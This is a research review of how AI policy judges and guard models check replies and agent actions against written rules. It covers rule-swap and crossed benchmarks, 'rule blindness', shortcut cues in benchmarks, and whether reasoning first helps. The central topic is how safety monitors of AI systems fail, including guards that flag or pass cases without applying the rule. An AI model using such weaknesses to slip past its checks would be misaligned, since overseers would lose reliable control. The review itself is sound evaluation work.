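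Translation mistakes are easier to fix than the misreadings of a model that judges the whole policy, because a person can read the formula and correct one line. But each mistake repeats in every case the formula covers, so it can do more damage than an occasional wrong answer. Few policy teams could closely check the 1,467 rules that the AWS system produced from one 274-page document. Using a stronger model as the checker doesn't remove the problem. Mazza and Levi point out that the correctness of their programs depends on how the supervising model reads the policy.

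### Could a small entailment model answer the questions?

The questions suit an entailment model well, because each one can be rewritten as a hypothesis, and the model's three labels correspond to yes, no and "not enough information". RoBERTa's results on QA4PC show that a network of this kind, with about 125 million parameters, can answer the questions to some extent. But its macro accuracy on single questions was 0.68, which is too low for most uses, and with only general training it was 0.59.

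Fact-checking research offers more direct evidence because it has tested entailment models on split claims. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), the evidence supports two parts of a three-part biomedical claim and refutes the third. An entailment check accepted the whole claim but rejected the third part when it judged each part separately. *WiCE* (2023), which checks claims from Wikipedia, found that splitting raised AUROC for most combinations of ready-made entailment model and dataset. It combined the parts' scores with a harmonic mean because the lowest score, equivalent to a strict AND, was too sensitive to single mistakes. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting can make no difference or do harm when the labels for the parts are unreliable or the evidence doesn't match each part.

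Like an entailment model, JevAct's judge, Kev, gives probabilities for fixed answers in one pass, without writing any text. Its versions range from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. In a single run of 50 airline tasks, an agent based on GPT-4.1 succeeded on 50.0 percent without checks, 57.1 percent with Kev's questions, 68.0 percent with ordinary code that checked facts such as dates and amounts, and 72.0 percent with both. The code checks therefore helped more than Kev's questions. Kev's smallest version gave the same answer as the largest on 90.6 percent of 609 decisions about whether an agent was giving up too early, so some of these questions don't need a large model. But on long records, the 9-billion-parameter version missed more invalid actions than the largest one.

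Goldzycher and Schneider's hate speech system combined an entailment model's verdicts on several hypotheses, but none of the systems for longer policies described here used a ready-made entailment model to answer the questions. Saeidi and colleagues trained their question-answering model on BoolQ but not on SNLI, so they didn't test this either. Researchers could test it fairly easily with QA4PC. They could rewrite its 3,492 test questions and scenarios as entailment pairs, run a current entailment model on them, and use the existing expressions to combine the labels.

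## Do policy judges use the rule they are given?

The same reply can break one company's policy and comply with another's, so a policy judge is only useful if its verdict depends on the rule. High accuracy on a test set doesn't show that it does. Suppose a privacy rule requires companies to delete personal data within 90 days, and a company keeps some for 400 days. A judge might correctly flag this because 400 is more than 90, or just because keeping data for over a year sounds bad. If most violations in a test set sound bad and most compliant cases sound harmless, a judge that ignores the rules will score almost as well as one that applies them.

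The example comes from *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026). Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues found that a guard model kept flagging the case after they removed the 90-day rule or replaced it with an unrelated one. They call this failure rule blindness.

### Changing the rule and keeping the case

A rule-swap test keeps the behavior fixed and changes or removes the rule. For example, the reply "Most adults take 20 mg once a day" breaks a rule against stating a drug dose. If the developer replaces that rule with "The chatbot may state the usual adult dose of any drug", the reply complies, and the verdict should change. The judge has to get both versions right, because a judge that always answers "violation" gets one right without using the rule or the reply.

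A verdict can correctly stay the same when the rule changes. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) kept the facts of legal cases fixed and changed the legal authority, for example from one article of a human rights convention to another. Two authorities can lead to the same outcome, so the paper treats pairs with different correct labels as the cleaner test. Testing a judge by deleting a rule from a longer policy has the same problem, since another rule may still forbid the behavior.

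### A detector that doesn't need the rule

Sadhu and colleagues first tested a detector of their own, which uses a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. They averaged the activations for a set of compliant texts and for a set of violating texts, then took the difference:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{compliant}} - \bar{a}_{\text{violating}}}{\lVert \bar{a}_{\text{compliant}} - \bar{a}_{\text{violating}} \rVert}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = a(x) \cdot \hat{d}$$

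Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations at the last token of text $x$. A new case gets a high score if its activations point in the direction of the compliant examples. The calculation takes almost no time once the model has processed the text.

The test data, OmniCompliance, cover 20 domains of law and platform policy. Each case has a rule, a scenario and an outcome such as a fine. The researchers removed the outcomes, which reveal the answer, and then altered the rules. The table shows the average AUROC over the 20 domains for the activation detector and a simple word-count model.

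| Input | Activation detector | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 | 0.896 |
| Scenario without a rule | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Scenario with another case's rule from the same domain | 0.955 | – |
| Scenario with a rule from a different domain | 0.955 | – |
| Rule without a scenario | 0.563 | 0.588 |

Deleting or replacing the rule didn't significantly lower the activation detector's score in any domain, but removing the scenario lowered it to near chance. Results on four larger language models were almost the same. The word-count model improved without the rule, presumably because the rule's words only added noise.

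The score of 0.952 is also less impressive because the researchers used labeled data to choose the best of 17 positions in the network. With the same choice, even a random direction scored 0.714. A direction fitted to distinguish positive from negative film reviews averaged 0.914. Much of the apparent compliance detection on these data could therefore be detection of an unfavorable tone.

These results are better evidence about OmniCompliance than about the detector. Sadhu and colleagues refitted the detector for each row of the table, so the version without rules could learn to rely on cues in the scenarios. Even a detector that normally used the rule could have scored equally well once refitted without it. The table shows that a detector can do well on this benchmark without the rule, so a high score is not evidence that a detector uses the rule.

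### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

Sadhu and colleagues ran similar checks on six more public compliance benchmarks. They extended partial-input baselines, which receive only one of the two texts, from entailment data to compliance data.

| Benchmark | Best word-count AUROC | Can it test rule use? |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | No |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | No |
| SafePyramid | above 0.90 | No |
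| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | No |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | Borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | Yes |
| IFEval | 0.574 | Yes |

On DynaBench, which pairs conversations with custom rules, the word-count model could predict labels from the conversation alone. On AIReg-Bench, it could predict them from the document under review alone, because the writing style reveals the label even though human experts assigned it. On SafePyramid, the conversation alone doesn't predict the label, but the text of the rule does, so a judge could score well without looking at the behavior. IFEval had the fewest cues of this kind. Its labels record whether a response followed instructions that a program can check, so they don't come from anyone's description of a violation.

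The division into usable and unusable benchmarks is partly a judgment call. Sadhu and colleagues ruled out a benchmark if the word-count score was high and their own detector didn't clearly beat it. FlexBench passed, although word counts scored 0.802 on it, far above guessing.

A shortcut in a test set also doesn't prove that a particular judge used it. The word-count model scored 0.982 on DynaBench when it was trained on part of the test set and tested on the rest. When it was trained on DynaBench's separate training data instead, it did little better than guessing on the test set. A guard model that had never seen the test labels would therefore have no obvious way to learn this shortcut. DynaBench scores are weak evidence that a judge uses the rule, but they aren't evidence that it ignores the rule.

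### Two rules crossed with two scenarios

Testing how a judge uses the rule requires cases where neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the label. Sadhu and colleagues first built 208 pairs in which the same scenario appears once with a permissive rule and once with a prohibitive one. The scenario alone can't predict the label in these pairs, but the rule alone can, because prohibitive rules go with violations. A simple classifier trained on a small model's activations scored 0.874 on the pairs, but it may have learned only to tell prohibitive rules from permissive ones.

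The crossed design removes this shortcut by using two rules and two scenarios. In one set, a bank applies simplified checks to a dormant account that holds $2,500.

| | Scenario A: a retail account | Scenario B: an institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: simplified checks allowed below $1,000 for retail accounts and below $5,000 for institutional ones | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule 2: the same rule with the two limits exchanged | Compliant | Violation |

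Each rule is paired with one scenario that violates it and one that complies with it, and each scenario violates one rule and complies with the other. To get all four pairs right, a judge must find the account type in the scenario, find the rule's limit for that type, and compare that limit with $2,500.

A judge that guesses at random has a one-in-two chance on each case, so its chance of getting the whole set right is

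$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16} = 6.25 \text{ percent}$$

A judge that ignores the rule does worse than this. It gives each scenario the same verdict under both rules, so it is right under one rule and wrong under the other. It therefore gets exactly two of the four cases right and never completes a set. Scores well below 6.25 percent suggest that a judge is ignoring one of the texts or giving every case the same verdict, rather than guessing.

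The full test has 200 such sets, 800 cases in total, from eight domains. A program assigned the labels by comparing the numbers, so they don't depend on anyone's reading of the law.

| Detector | AUROC | Whole sets right (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0.0 |
| Activation detector fitted on OmniCompliance | 0.50–0.54 | 0.0–3.5 |
| Best activation detector trained on crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0 |
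| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0.0–0.5 |
| LPG-4B, a guard that takes custom rules | 0.535 | 1.0 |
| 8B language model, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0.0 |
| The same language model, reasoning first | 0.849 | 74.4 |

The simple classifier scored 0.874 on the single-scenario pairs but only 0.507 when trained on the crossed cases. Its higher score probably came from recognizing prohibitive rules. Activation detectors worked somewhat better with larger language models, but even the best detector completed only about one set in nine.

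The last two rows use the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the same rules and scenarios. It completed no sets when it had to give its verdict in a single token, but about three quarters of them when it could write out its reasoning first. So a model of this size can solve much of the task, but apparently not in one step.

The comparison is small, though, because the researchers tested the reasoning version on only 40 sets, with one prompt, to save computing time. One set probably dropped out, since 74.4 percent matches 29 of 39 sets and no whole number out of 40. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 58.9 to 85.4 percent, but all of it is far above what the fast detectors achieved. Sadhu and colleagues do not conclude that reasoning is necessary, because they gave the reasoning version more computation and tested only one model this way.

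### How far the crossed results reach

The table's rows for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard provide little evidence about rule use. Both guards apply fixed harm categories and never receive the rule in this test, so they couldn't have done better than chance. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as a limit on what these guards are for. This limit matters to a company that uses one of them to check its own policy, but the company could learn the same thing from the documentation.

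The crossed cases also all depend on numeric thresholds. The sets cover deadlines, exemptions, consent and other subjects, but in each one the judge has to match a category to the right limit and then compare two numbers. A detector could fail at this and still follow a simpler rule such as "Do not state a drug dose", which requires no comparison. Changing that rule to "You may state a drug dose" also turns a prohibition into a permission, whereas swapping $1,000 and $5,000 leaves the rest of the rule unchanged. Near-chance results on the crossed cases are therefore good evidence that fast detectors mishandle rules with numeric thresholds, but weaker evidence that they would ignore a change from "may" to "must not".

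### Removing one rule from a policy

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) used simpler rule changes to test DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to apply custom rules, and Qwen3-4B, a general language model, with and without reasoning. Each case came with a list of rules. For cases that broke at least one rule, the researchers removed only the violated rules, so the correct verdict changed to "safe".

| Model | Verdict correctly changes to "safe" (percent) |
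|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 82 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36 |

The specialized guard did worst, failing to switch to "safe" in almost two thirds of cases once the relevant rule was gone. Li and colleagues suggest that training on policy data weakened an ability that general models still have.

That explanation is plausible, but Qwen3-4B without reasoning is a poor comparison because it leans towards "safe", which is an advantage in a test where the correct answer has become "safe". With the full policy, it missed so many violations that its F1 was only 26.9 percent, compared with 56.6 percent for DynaGuard-8B. Qwen3-4B with reasoning is a fairer comparison. Its F1 was 55.1 percent, yet it responded correctly to the missing rule more than twice as often as DynaGuard.

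When Li and colleagues removed the whole policy, all three models called nearly everything safe, so F1 fell below 6 percent. This shows that the models don't ignore the policy, but a model that only detected whether it had any rules would behave the same way. Together, the two results suggest that DynaGuard is more likely to flag a violation when it has rules to enforce, often even when the remaining rules don't cover the case.

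F1 depends on the threshold, so its drop also doesn't show that the models lost their ability to tell violations from compliant cases. Sadhu and colleagues ran LPG-4B, the guard that Li and colleagues developed, on DynaBench and measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The guard ranked cases best with no policy at all, scoring 0.913, compared with 0.681 with the correct policy and 0.687 with a policy from an unrelated case. Sadhu and colleagues suspect that a long policy pushes part of the conversation out of the 1,024 tokens the guard can take in, so this isn't a clean test of rule use either. But it does show that the choice of metric can easily change how important the policy appears.

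### Reordering the rules

The order of the rules in a policy does not normally affect what they require. Li and colleagues gave models the same rules in different orders to test whether the order affected their verdicts.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders | Consistent verdicts (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7 | 74.2 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6 | 72.8 | 79.6 |
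| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 77.3 | 77.7 | 89.1 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7 | 67.1 | 65.7 |

Reordering the list lowered DynaGuard-8B's score by 7.4 points but raised the score of GuardReasoner-3B, another guard model that reasons in writing, by 6.4. GuardReasoner-3B's verdicts were still the least consistent. They changed in a third of cases, which makes it an unreliable judge even though its average score rose.

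Li and colleagues treat sensitivity to order and indifference to a missing rule as signs of the same failure, but a judge can show one without the other. A judge that never read the policy would give the same verdicts after reordering, since nothing it relied on would have changed. Consistency under reordering is a good sign only if the judge also responds when the content of a rule changes.

### Citing the right rule without applying it

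LPG-4B, a guard model with 4 billion parameters, was built to address these weaknesses. It reasons through ten internal steps that produce no text, then gives a verdict with the numbers of the violated rules. Li and colleagues varied the training data so that the same list of rules almost never appeared twice. They also made a harder version of DynaBench by shuffling many of the rule lists and removing the violated rules from 30 percent of the unsafe cases. LPG-4B's accuracy fell from 73.9 percent on the original to 72.2 percent on the harder version, while DynaGuard-4B's fell from 71.8 to 59.5 percent.

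Most cases in the harder version still have their violated rules in place or never broke a rule, so overall accuracy, despite its apparent improvement, is a poor measure of performance on cases whose violated rules are no longer in place. Sadhu and colleagues tested LPG on those directly. They gave the guard 200 violations from their crossed cases, each with the violated rule and four irrelevant ones, and it flagged 182. They then changed the list of rules and counted how many of these 182 verdicts became "safe".

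| Change | Verdicts that became "safe" (percent) | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the violated rule | 44.5 | 100 |
| Remove all the rules | 44.5 | 100 |
| Replace the violated rule with its counterpart, which allows the behavior | 7.1 | 100 |
| Add more irrelevant rules | 2.7 | 0 |

LPG correctly identified the position of the violated rule in 91 to 95 percent of cases, but what the rule said hardly affected the verdict. Replacing the violated rule with one that permits the behavior had about as little effect as reordering the rules, which left 92.5 percent of verdicts the same.

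The guard often let the case pass when no rule on the subject was present. When one was, it nearly always reported a violation, even if the rule allowed what had happened. This difference, between 44.5 and 7.1 percent, is roughly what one would expect from a judge that checks whether a rule and a case are about the same thing.

Sadhu and colleagues say in their summary that deleting or replacing the rule leaves detection accuracy unchanged for every guard they tested. That claim is too strong for LPG, because deleting the rule changed almost half of its verdicts. The "permissive" rule behind the 7.1 percent figure is the other rule from the same crossed set, so it contains the same words and numbers in a different arrangement. The result shows that LPG doesn't match limits to categories, but nobody has shown that it would keep flagging a case if a plain prohibition were changed to a plain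 permission.

A correct citation is still poor evidence that a judge applied the rule, and this problem extends beyond guard models. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested language models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied. The best model changed its verdict in 65.0 percent of cases, and another did so in only 48.9 percent. This test changed the facts rather than the rule, but the practical lesson is similar. A company that audits its judge by reading the clause numbers in the reports would be wrongly reassured by LPG's output.

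### Judges whose verdicts do follow the rule

Other studies found that some judges, including fast ones, respond to changes in the policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave language models records of what AI agents had done, along with a strict or a lenient version of the same policy. The strict version might forbid "any violation", while the lenient one mentions only "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32 and 71 percent of the verdicts, depending on the model, and almost all of the changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should.

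Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges use the policy. But a judge could pass this test without comparing any rule with the case, by roughly estimating how bad each case is and applying a higher threshold whenever the policy sounds lenient. The crossed design excludes this possibility because its two rules are equally strict.

The same study reworded policies without changing their meaning, for example by moving an exception from the middle of a rule to the front of the document. These changes reversed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts, not counting the share that changed when the researchers reran the same prompt. That is well below the 32 percent for meaningful changes, which suggests that judges react more strongly to changes in meaning, although Weng and colleagues call the two reactions comparable. Rewording caused no excess reversals in a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

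*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct counterevidence about fast classifiers. Its classifier has 2 billion parameters and gives its verdict without writing any text. The researchers left the model unchanged and edited rules on five subjects: who may receive a document, what an agent may publish, where it may store data, how long it may keep data, and who may authorize security work. For each subject, they wrote six actions whose correct verdict changed with the edit and six whose correct verdict stayed the same.

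The classifier has two outputs, one that chooses between "compliant" and "violation" and one that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe".

| Output | Verdict should change: correct | Verdict should stay: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant or violation | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Safe or unsafe | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

A classifier that ignored the rule would have failed every item in the first column, so this one uses the rule. Most of its errors concern data retention. When Hu and colleagues cut the limit for keeping data from 90 to 30 days, the first output still labeled all six affected actions compliant. The second output caught those six but wrongly marked as unsafe six others in which the agent kept data for only 14 days. On the other four subjects, the first output got 21 of 24 changes right and the second made no mistakes.

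These results agree with the crossed benchmark. Both studies found that classifiers that answer in one step have trouble with a numeric limit, and Hu and colleagues found that they can follow other changes. Rule blindness therefore looks more like a failure on rules that take several steps to apply than a general property of fast judges. But 60 hand-made items are a small sample, and the researchers wrote the rules to have clear answers, which real policies often don't.

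### Training a judge on changed rules

Judges may ignore the rule because they can usually answer correctly without it, so several developers have tried to build training data that makes the rule necessary. The training data for *Shieldstral* (2026), a guard model, pair the same text with two similar category definitions, one that requires the answer "yes" and one that requires "no". *CoPE* (2025) describes a small model trained on policies that contradict each other about similar content, ranging from very permissive to very strict. A model that relied on a general idea of harmful content would get many of these examples wrong, so training pushes it to use the policy text.

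*AdaGuard*, which reasons in writing about the policies it is given, is also trained on pairs of examples in which only the policy or only the record changes. Its largest version was 89.5 percent accurate on a test set made in the same way, compared with 64.1 percent for DynaGuard-8B. On DynaBench, however, DynaGuard-8B led by 80.1 percent to 76.8. Each guard did better than the other on data from its own developers. Overall accuracy also doesn't measure how often AdaGuard got both versions of a pair right, which would show whether the training worked as intended.

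### Entailment models remain untested

Sadhu and colleagues tested activation detectors, guard models and a language model. Neither they nor Li and colleagues tested a standard entailment cross-encoder, so the claim that entailment models don't use the rule they are given is an inference from other kinds of model.

The nearest evidence comes from *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), which presents Certo, a model that chooses the action a rule requires from a list of options. One version processes the rule, the situation and a possible action together, as a cross-encoder does. Another encodes the action separately, as a bi-encoder does, so that it can reuse the encoding. With 17 possible actions, the joint version always chose the right one, while the separate version did so only 24 percent of the time. On 36 real questions about insurance, policies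 and contracts, the joint version was right 86 percent of the time and the separate version 50 percent.

So a model that processes everything together in one pass can produce the answers that a rule requires, but it is less certain that it gets them from the rule. In the synthetic examples, a policy says to release a payment unless the request is past its deadline, so a late request should be refused. A model could learn to associate "past the deadline" with refusing, without using the policy. Rajput and colleagues point this out and say that they have not yet run the decisive control, which would change only the rule. Certo also has 4 billion parameters, about ten times as many as a large entailment model.

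SNLI's design gives a reason to expect entailment models to behave differently from the detectors in the audit, at least in framing (a), where the reply is the premise and a statement derived from the rule is the hypothesis. Each SNLI premise has one hypothesis per label, so a model that used only the premise would be right a third of the time, and training does not reward ignoring the hypothesis. In that respect, ordinary entailment data resemble the contradictory policies used to train CoPE. The known shortcut in such data is to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. In framing (a), a judge using this shortcut would react to the wording of the rule and give too little weight to the reply.

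Framing (b) is riskier because it makes the policy the premise and the description of the case the hypothesis. A model that relied on the hypothesis would judge the case by its wording and ignore the policy, which is rule blindness. Such a judge might flag "the chatbot told a user to stop taking a drug" under any policy, including one written for doctors. Only a test could show how often this would happen in practice.

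The test would be easy to run and needn't involve arithmetic. A developer could write two statements, "The reply states the dose of a prescription drug" and "The reply states the dose of an over-the-counter drug", and a matching reply for each that names a drug and its dose. Each statement is true of one reply and false of the other, so a model that ignores either text gets only two of the four pairs right. For framing (b), the developer could use one policy that allows doses only for prescription drugs and another that allows them only for over-the-counter drugs, with a description of each reply as the hypothesis. Fifty sets make 200 pairs, which CrossingGuard's large model could process in under a second.

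## Do language models that reason first judge policy better?

Writing out steps before a verdict should help a model apply rules that take several steps. In the crossed cases, which test numeric limits, it raised the same model's AUROC from 0.507 to 0.849, but those cases were built to need several steps. On broader policy benchmarks the advantage is much smaller, and on some policies reasoning makes the verdicts worse.

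### What the written steps add

Suppose an airline's policy says that refunds above $200 need a manager's approval, and a later section exempts flights the airline cancelled. A support agent refunds $240 for a cancelled flight without asking a manager. To see that the refund complies, a judge has to find the clause on refunds, compare $240 with $200, find the exception in the later section, and check that the airline, not the passenger, cancelled the flight.

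A model that answers immediately has to check every condition in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so a longer chain of conditions gets no extra computation. If the model first writes "$240 is above the limit, so this needs approval unless an exception applies", it can use that sentence when producing the next one. Each step is then about as hard as a simple entailment question. But if the model misreads the first condition, the later steps build on the mistake, and writing several sentences about a possible violation may lead it to find one that didn't happen.

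### Naming every rule a conversation breaks

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten large language models, each at its highest reasoning setting, on 1,000 conversations from ten areas such as privacy and fraud. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty. L0, the easiest, has about 16 rules that a judge can check separately. L1 adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in total. L2 rewrites the policy in invented terms, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety rules. The judge has to name every violated rule, usually five to seven of them. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it named exactly the right set.

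| Judge | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| Average of the ten language models, whole policy | 49.5 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B (a guard model), whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
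| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

These scores are lower than accuracy on individual rules, because a single mistake makes the whole case count as wrong. If errors on separate rules were independent, GPT-5.5's 54.0 percent on L0 would mean it judged about 96 percent of individual rules correctly ($0.96^{16} \approx 0.52$). On the same assumption, its 35.3 percent on L1 also works out to about 96 percent per rule, so much of the drop from L0 to L1 may come from the longer list of rules. On L2, it works out to 94 percent per rule.

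Errors in the labels also limit how high a judge can score. Three language models voted on each label, and experts agreed with over 90 percent of the labels in the sample they checked. If only 2 percent of the labels were wrong, a perfect judge would match the stored set in 72 percent of L0 cases and 51 percent of L2 cases.

Judging one rule at a time raised the guard model's score on L1 from 2.0 to 42.3 percent. GPT-5.5 gained 16 points on L1 but lost 6 on L0. Scores on L1 rose because in this version the researchers had already put together the relevant parts of the policy for each rule. In actual use, a judge would have to find the exceptions itself, or a developer would have to attach each exception to its rule in advance.

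Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort, using a more lenient score that gives some credit for nearly correct sets. The extra effort made little difference on L0 but added 5.5 points on L1 and 14.5 on L2. This fits the idea that reasoning mainly helps when rules interact or use unfamiliar definitions. However, a model at low effort can still write some reasoning steps, so the test compares more reasoning with less.

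Reasoning doesn't eliminate errors from relying on surface wording either. GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a chatbot for making a prohibited statement when the chatbot had only attributed it to someone else or denied it. Models also applied exceptions too readily when a phrase in the conversation resembled an exception's condition, because they missed context that ruled the exception out. Small entailment models make similar mistakes with "if" clauses and quoted hate speech.

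### The same model with and without reasoning

The cleanest comparisons use a single model that can answer with or without reasoning first. *AdaGuard* trains a guard with three modes: one in which it never reasons, one in which it reasons about every policy, and an automatic mode in which it predicts how hard each policy will be to apply and reasons only about the hard ones. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter version's F1 on policies that were not in its training data, along with the average time and length of its output.

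| Judge | F1 (percent) | Seconds per case | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.6 | 116 |
| AdaGuard, automatic | 88.2 | 7.5 | 669 |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 88.2 | 11.6 | 1,069 |
| DynaGuard-8B, no reasoning | 79.6 | 2.3 | 58 |
| DynaGuard-8B, reasoning | 79.4 | 6.7 | 151 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, low effort | 86.7 | 8.1 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, medium effort | 86.6 | 22.1 | 570 |
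| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, high effort | 77.7 | 63.0 | 1,600 |

Reasoning raised AdaGuard's score by 1.6 points but made it more than four times slower. DynaGuard's score did not improve with reasoning. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter guard model lost 9 points at high reasoning effort, possibly because long outputs reached the length limit before giving a verdict, or because the reasoning led the model to abandon correct answers.

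The average gain from reasoning is small, but the gain on hard cases is larger. *AdaGuard* calls a case hard if three other models tended to disagree about it. Before the last stage of training, reasoning raised AdaGuard's F1 on hard cases by 7 to 9 points and barely changed it on easy ones. A second model trained the same way improved from 21.8 to 44.9 percent on hard cases. Only about 15 percent of the training pairs were hard. If the test set is similar, reasoning has little room to improve results on most of its cases.

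Reasoning also turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones. Late in training, the researchers compared each verdict AdaGuard reached by reasoning with a separate one it gave without reasoning. In about 23 percent of cases, only the verdict with reasoning was right, and in about 17 percent, only the one without reasoning was. Some verdicts would change between any two runs, so reasoning didn't cause all of these reversals. Still, the net gain of six points doesn't show how many individual verdicts change.

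*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for another guard with 4 billion parameters, separately for each of nine kinds of custom policy.

| Policy | F1, direct answer | F1, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Game developer | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Tax | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Finance | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 |
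| Language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| General safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Film | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The average is 0.85 with or without reasoning. Reasoning helps a lot with games and hurts a lot with films. A split between technical rules such as tax, where reasoning might help, and familiar harms, where it might hurt, wouldn't explain this. Some of the differences may also be noise, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. A company could not predict from this table what reasoning would do for its own policy, so it would have to try both modes on labeled cases.

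How a developer trains the reasoning also matters. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained judges for three of Meta's moderation tasks. When the training rewarded only correct labels, the judge's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. On one task, adding rewards for length and reasoning quality raised an 8-billion-parameter model's F1 from 0.49 to 0.61. The confidence intervals overlap, but a second model improved by about as much. Poor results with reasoning on may therefore reflect poor training of the reasoning more than a limit of the approach.

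### Extra argument steps can make a judge worse

A company may want to check what employees ask of its AI system before the system acts. Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote 225 such requests and nine policies, all prohibitions, for *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*. Many of the compliant requests resemble violations. For example, one policy forbids asking for temporary session files, and a compliant request asks to store the user's own files "only temporarily". The judge must either say that a request complies or name the one policy it breaks.

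The study tested 13 prompting methods on six open models. The highest accuracy was 55.11 percent, from gpt-oss-120B with the simplest method, a single prompt containing all nine policies. Since about 53 percent of the requests comply, a judge that approved everything would have scored nearly as well, but it would have caught no violations, while gpt-oss-120B caught a little over half of them.

Cisneros-Velarde recommends small models partly because Gemma 3 1B had the second-highest accuracy, 53.33 percent. But that model approved almost everything, and correctly identified violations contributed less than 1 percentage point of its accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B reached the same accuracy with a different method and caught about a fifth of the violations, which makes it the more useful judge.

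Several methods forced the model to argue. In one, the model took each policy separately and wrote a case that the request complied and a case that it didn't, then decided between them. With this method, gpt-oss-120B fell to 23.56 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B got nothing right because it flagged every request, usually under several policies. Most of gpt-oss-120B's drop came from checking the policies one at a time, which alone lowered its score to 27.56 percent. A compliant request passes only if all nine verdicts are correct, so each separate check adds another chance of a false alarm.

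These results show that a developer can't count on getting better verdicts by adding a debate to the prompt. They don't show that reasoning fails, because the only reasoning model in the study, gpt-oss-120B, is also the largest, and Cisneros-Velarde didn't run it with reasoning turned off.

### Judging a sequence of actions

When an AI agent uses websites, the judge receives a list of actions instead of a reply. A rule may concern the order of the actions, such as asking for confirmation before clicking "Delete", or their total cost. An agent with a $200 budget breaks the rule by buying five $50 items, even though no single purchase exceeds the budget. Scoring each action separately and keeping the highest score, which works for checking summaries, would miss this violation. The judge has to keep track of earlier actions and their running total.

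A judge that reads the finished record can only report a violation, and some actions can't be undone. To prevent a violation, a judge has to decide after each step, using only the record up to that point.

In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) built PolicyGuardBench, which has 59,997 pairs, each with a policy and an action record. The records come from 733 runs on five kinds of website and average 9.3 actions each. They also trained a guard, PolicyGuard-4B, that outputs only "violation" or "no violation".

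| Judge | Accuracy (percent) | F1 (percent) | Milliseconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 90.1 | 87.6 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, without this training | 69.0 | 53.5 | 25.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6 | 87.7 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 88.8 | 305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.8 | 86.8 | 1,238 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.4 | 59.5 | 175 |

PolicyGuard-4B nearly matches the best large model in less than a tenth of the time, so a judge doesn't need to write out steps to do well here. Llama Guard 4, which has fixed harm categories, does no better than flagging everything, which would be 42.4 percent accurate because 42.4 percent of the cases in the data are violations.

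The benchmark can't distinguish between the top models, though. A language model assigned most of the labels, and people who relabeled 287 pairs agreed with the existing labels on 89.8 percent of them. When several judges match the labels about 90 percent of the time, a half-point difference means little. PolicyGuard-4B was also trained on labels made in the same way as the test labels, so it may have learned the labeling model's biases. It did almost as well on a kind of website left out of its training (90.8 percent against 93.3), which Wen and colleagues take as evidence that it learned something general about compliance. But the policies and labels for that kind of website came from the same process.

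Most of PolicyGuard-4B's errors are missed violations. They often involve totals and conditional rules, where writing out the steps would be most likely to help. The study doesn't compare the same model with and without reasoning, so it doesn't test this.

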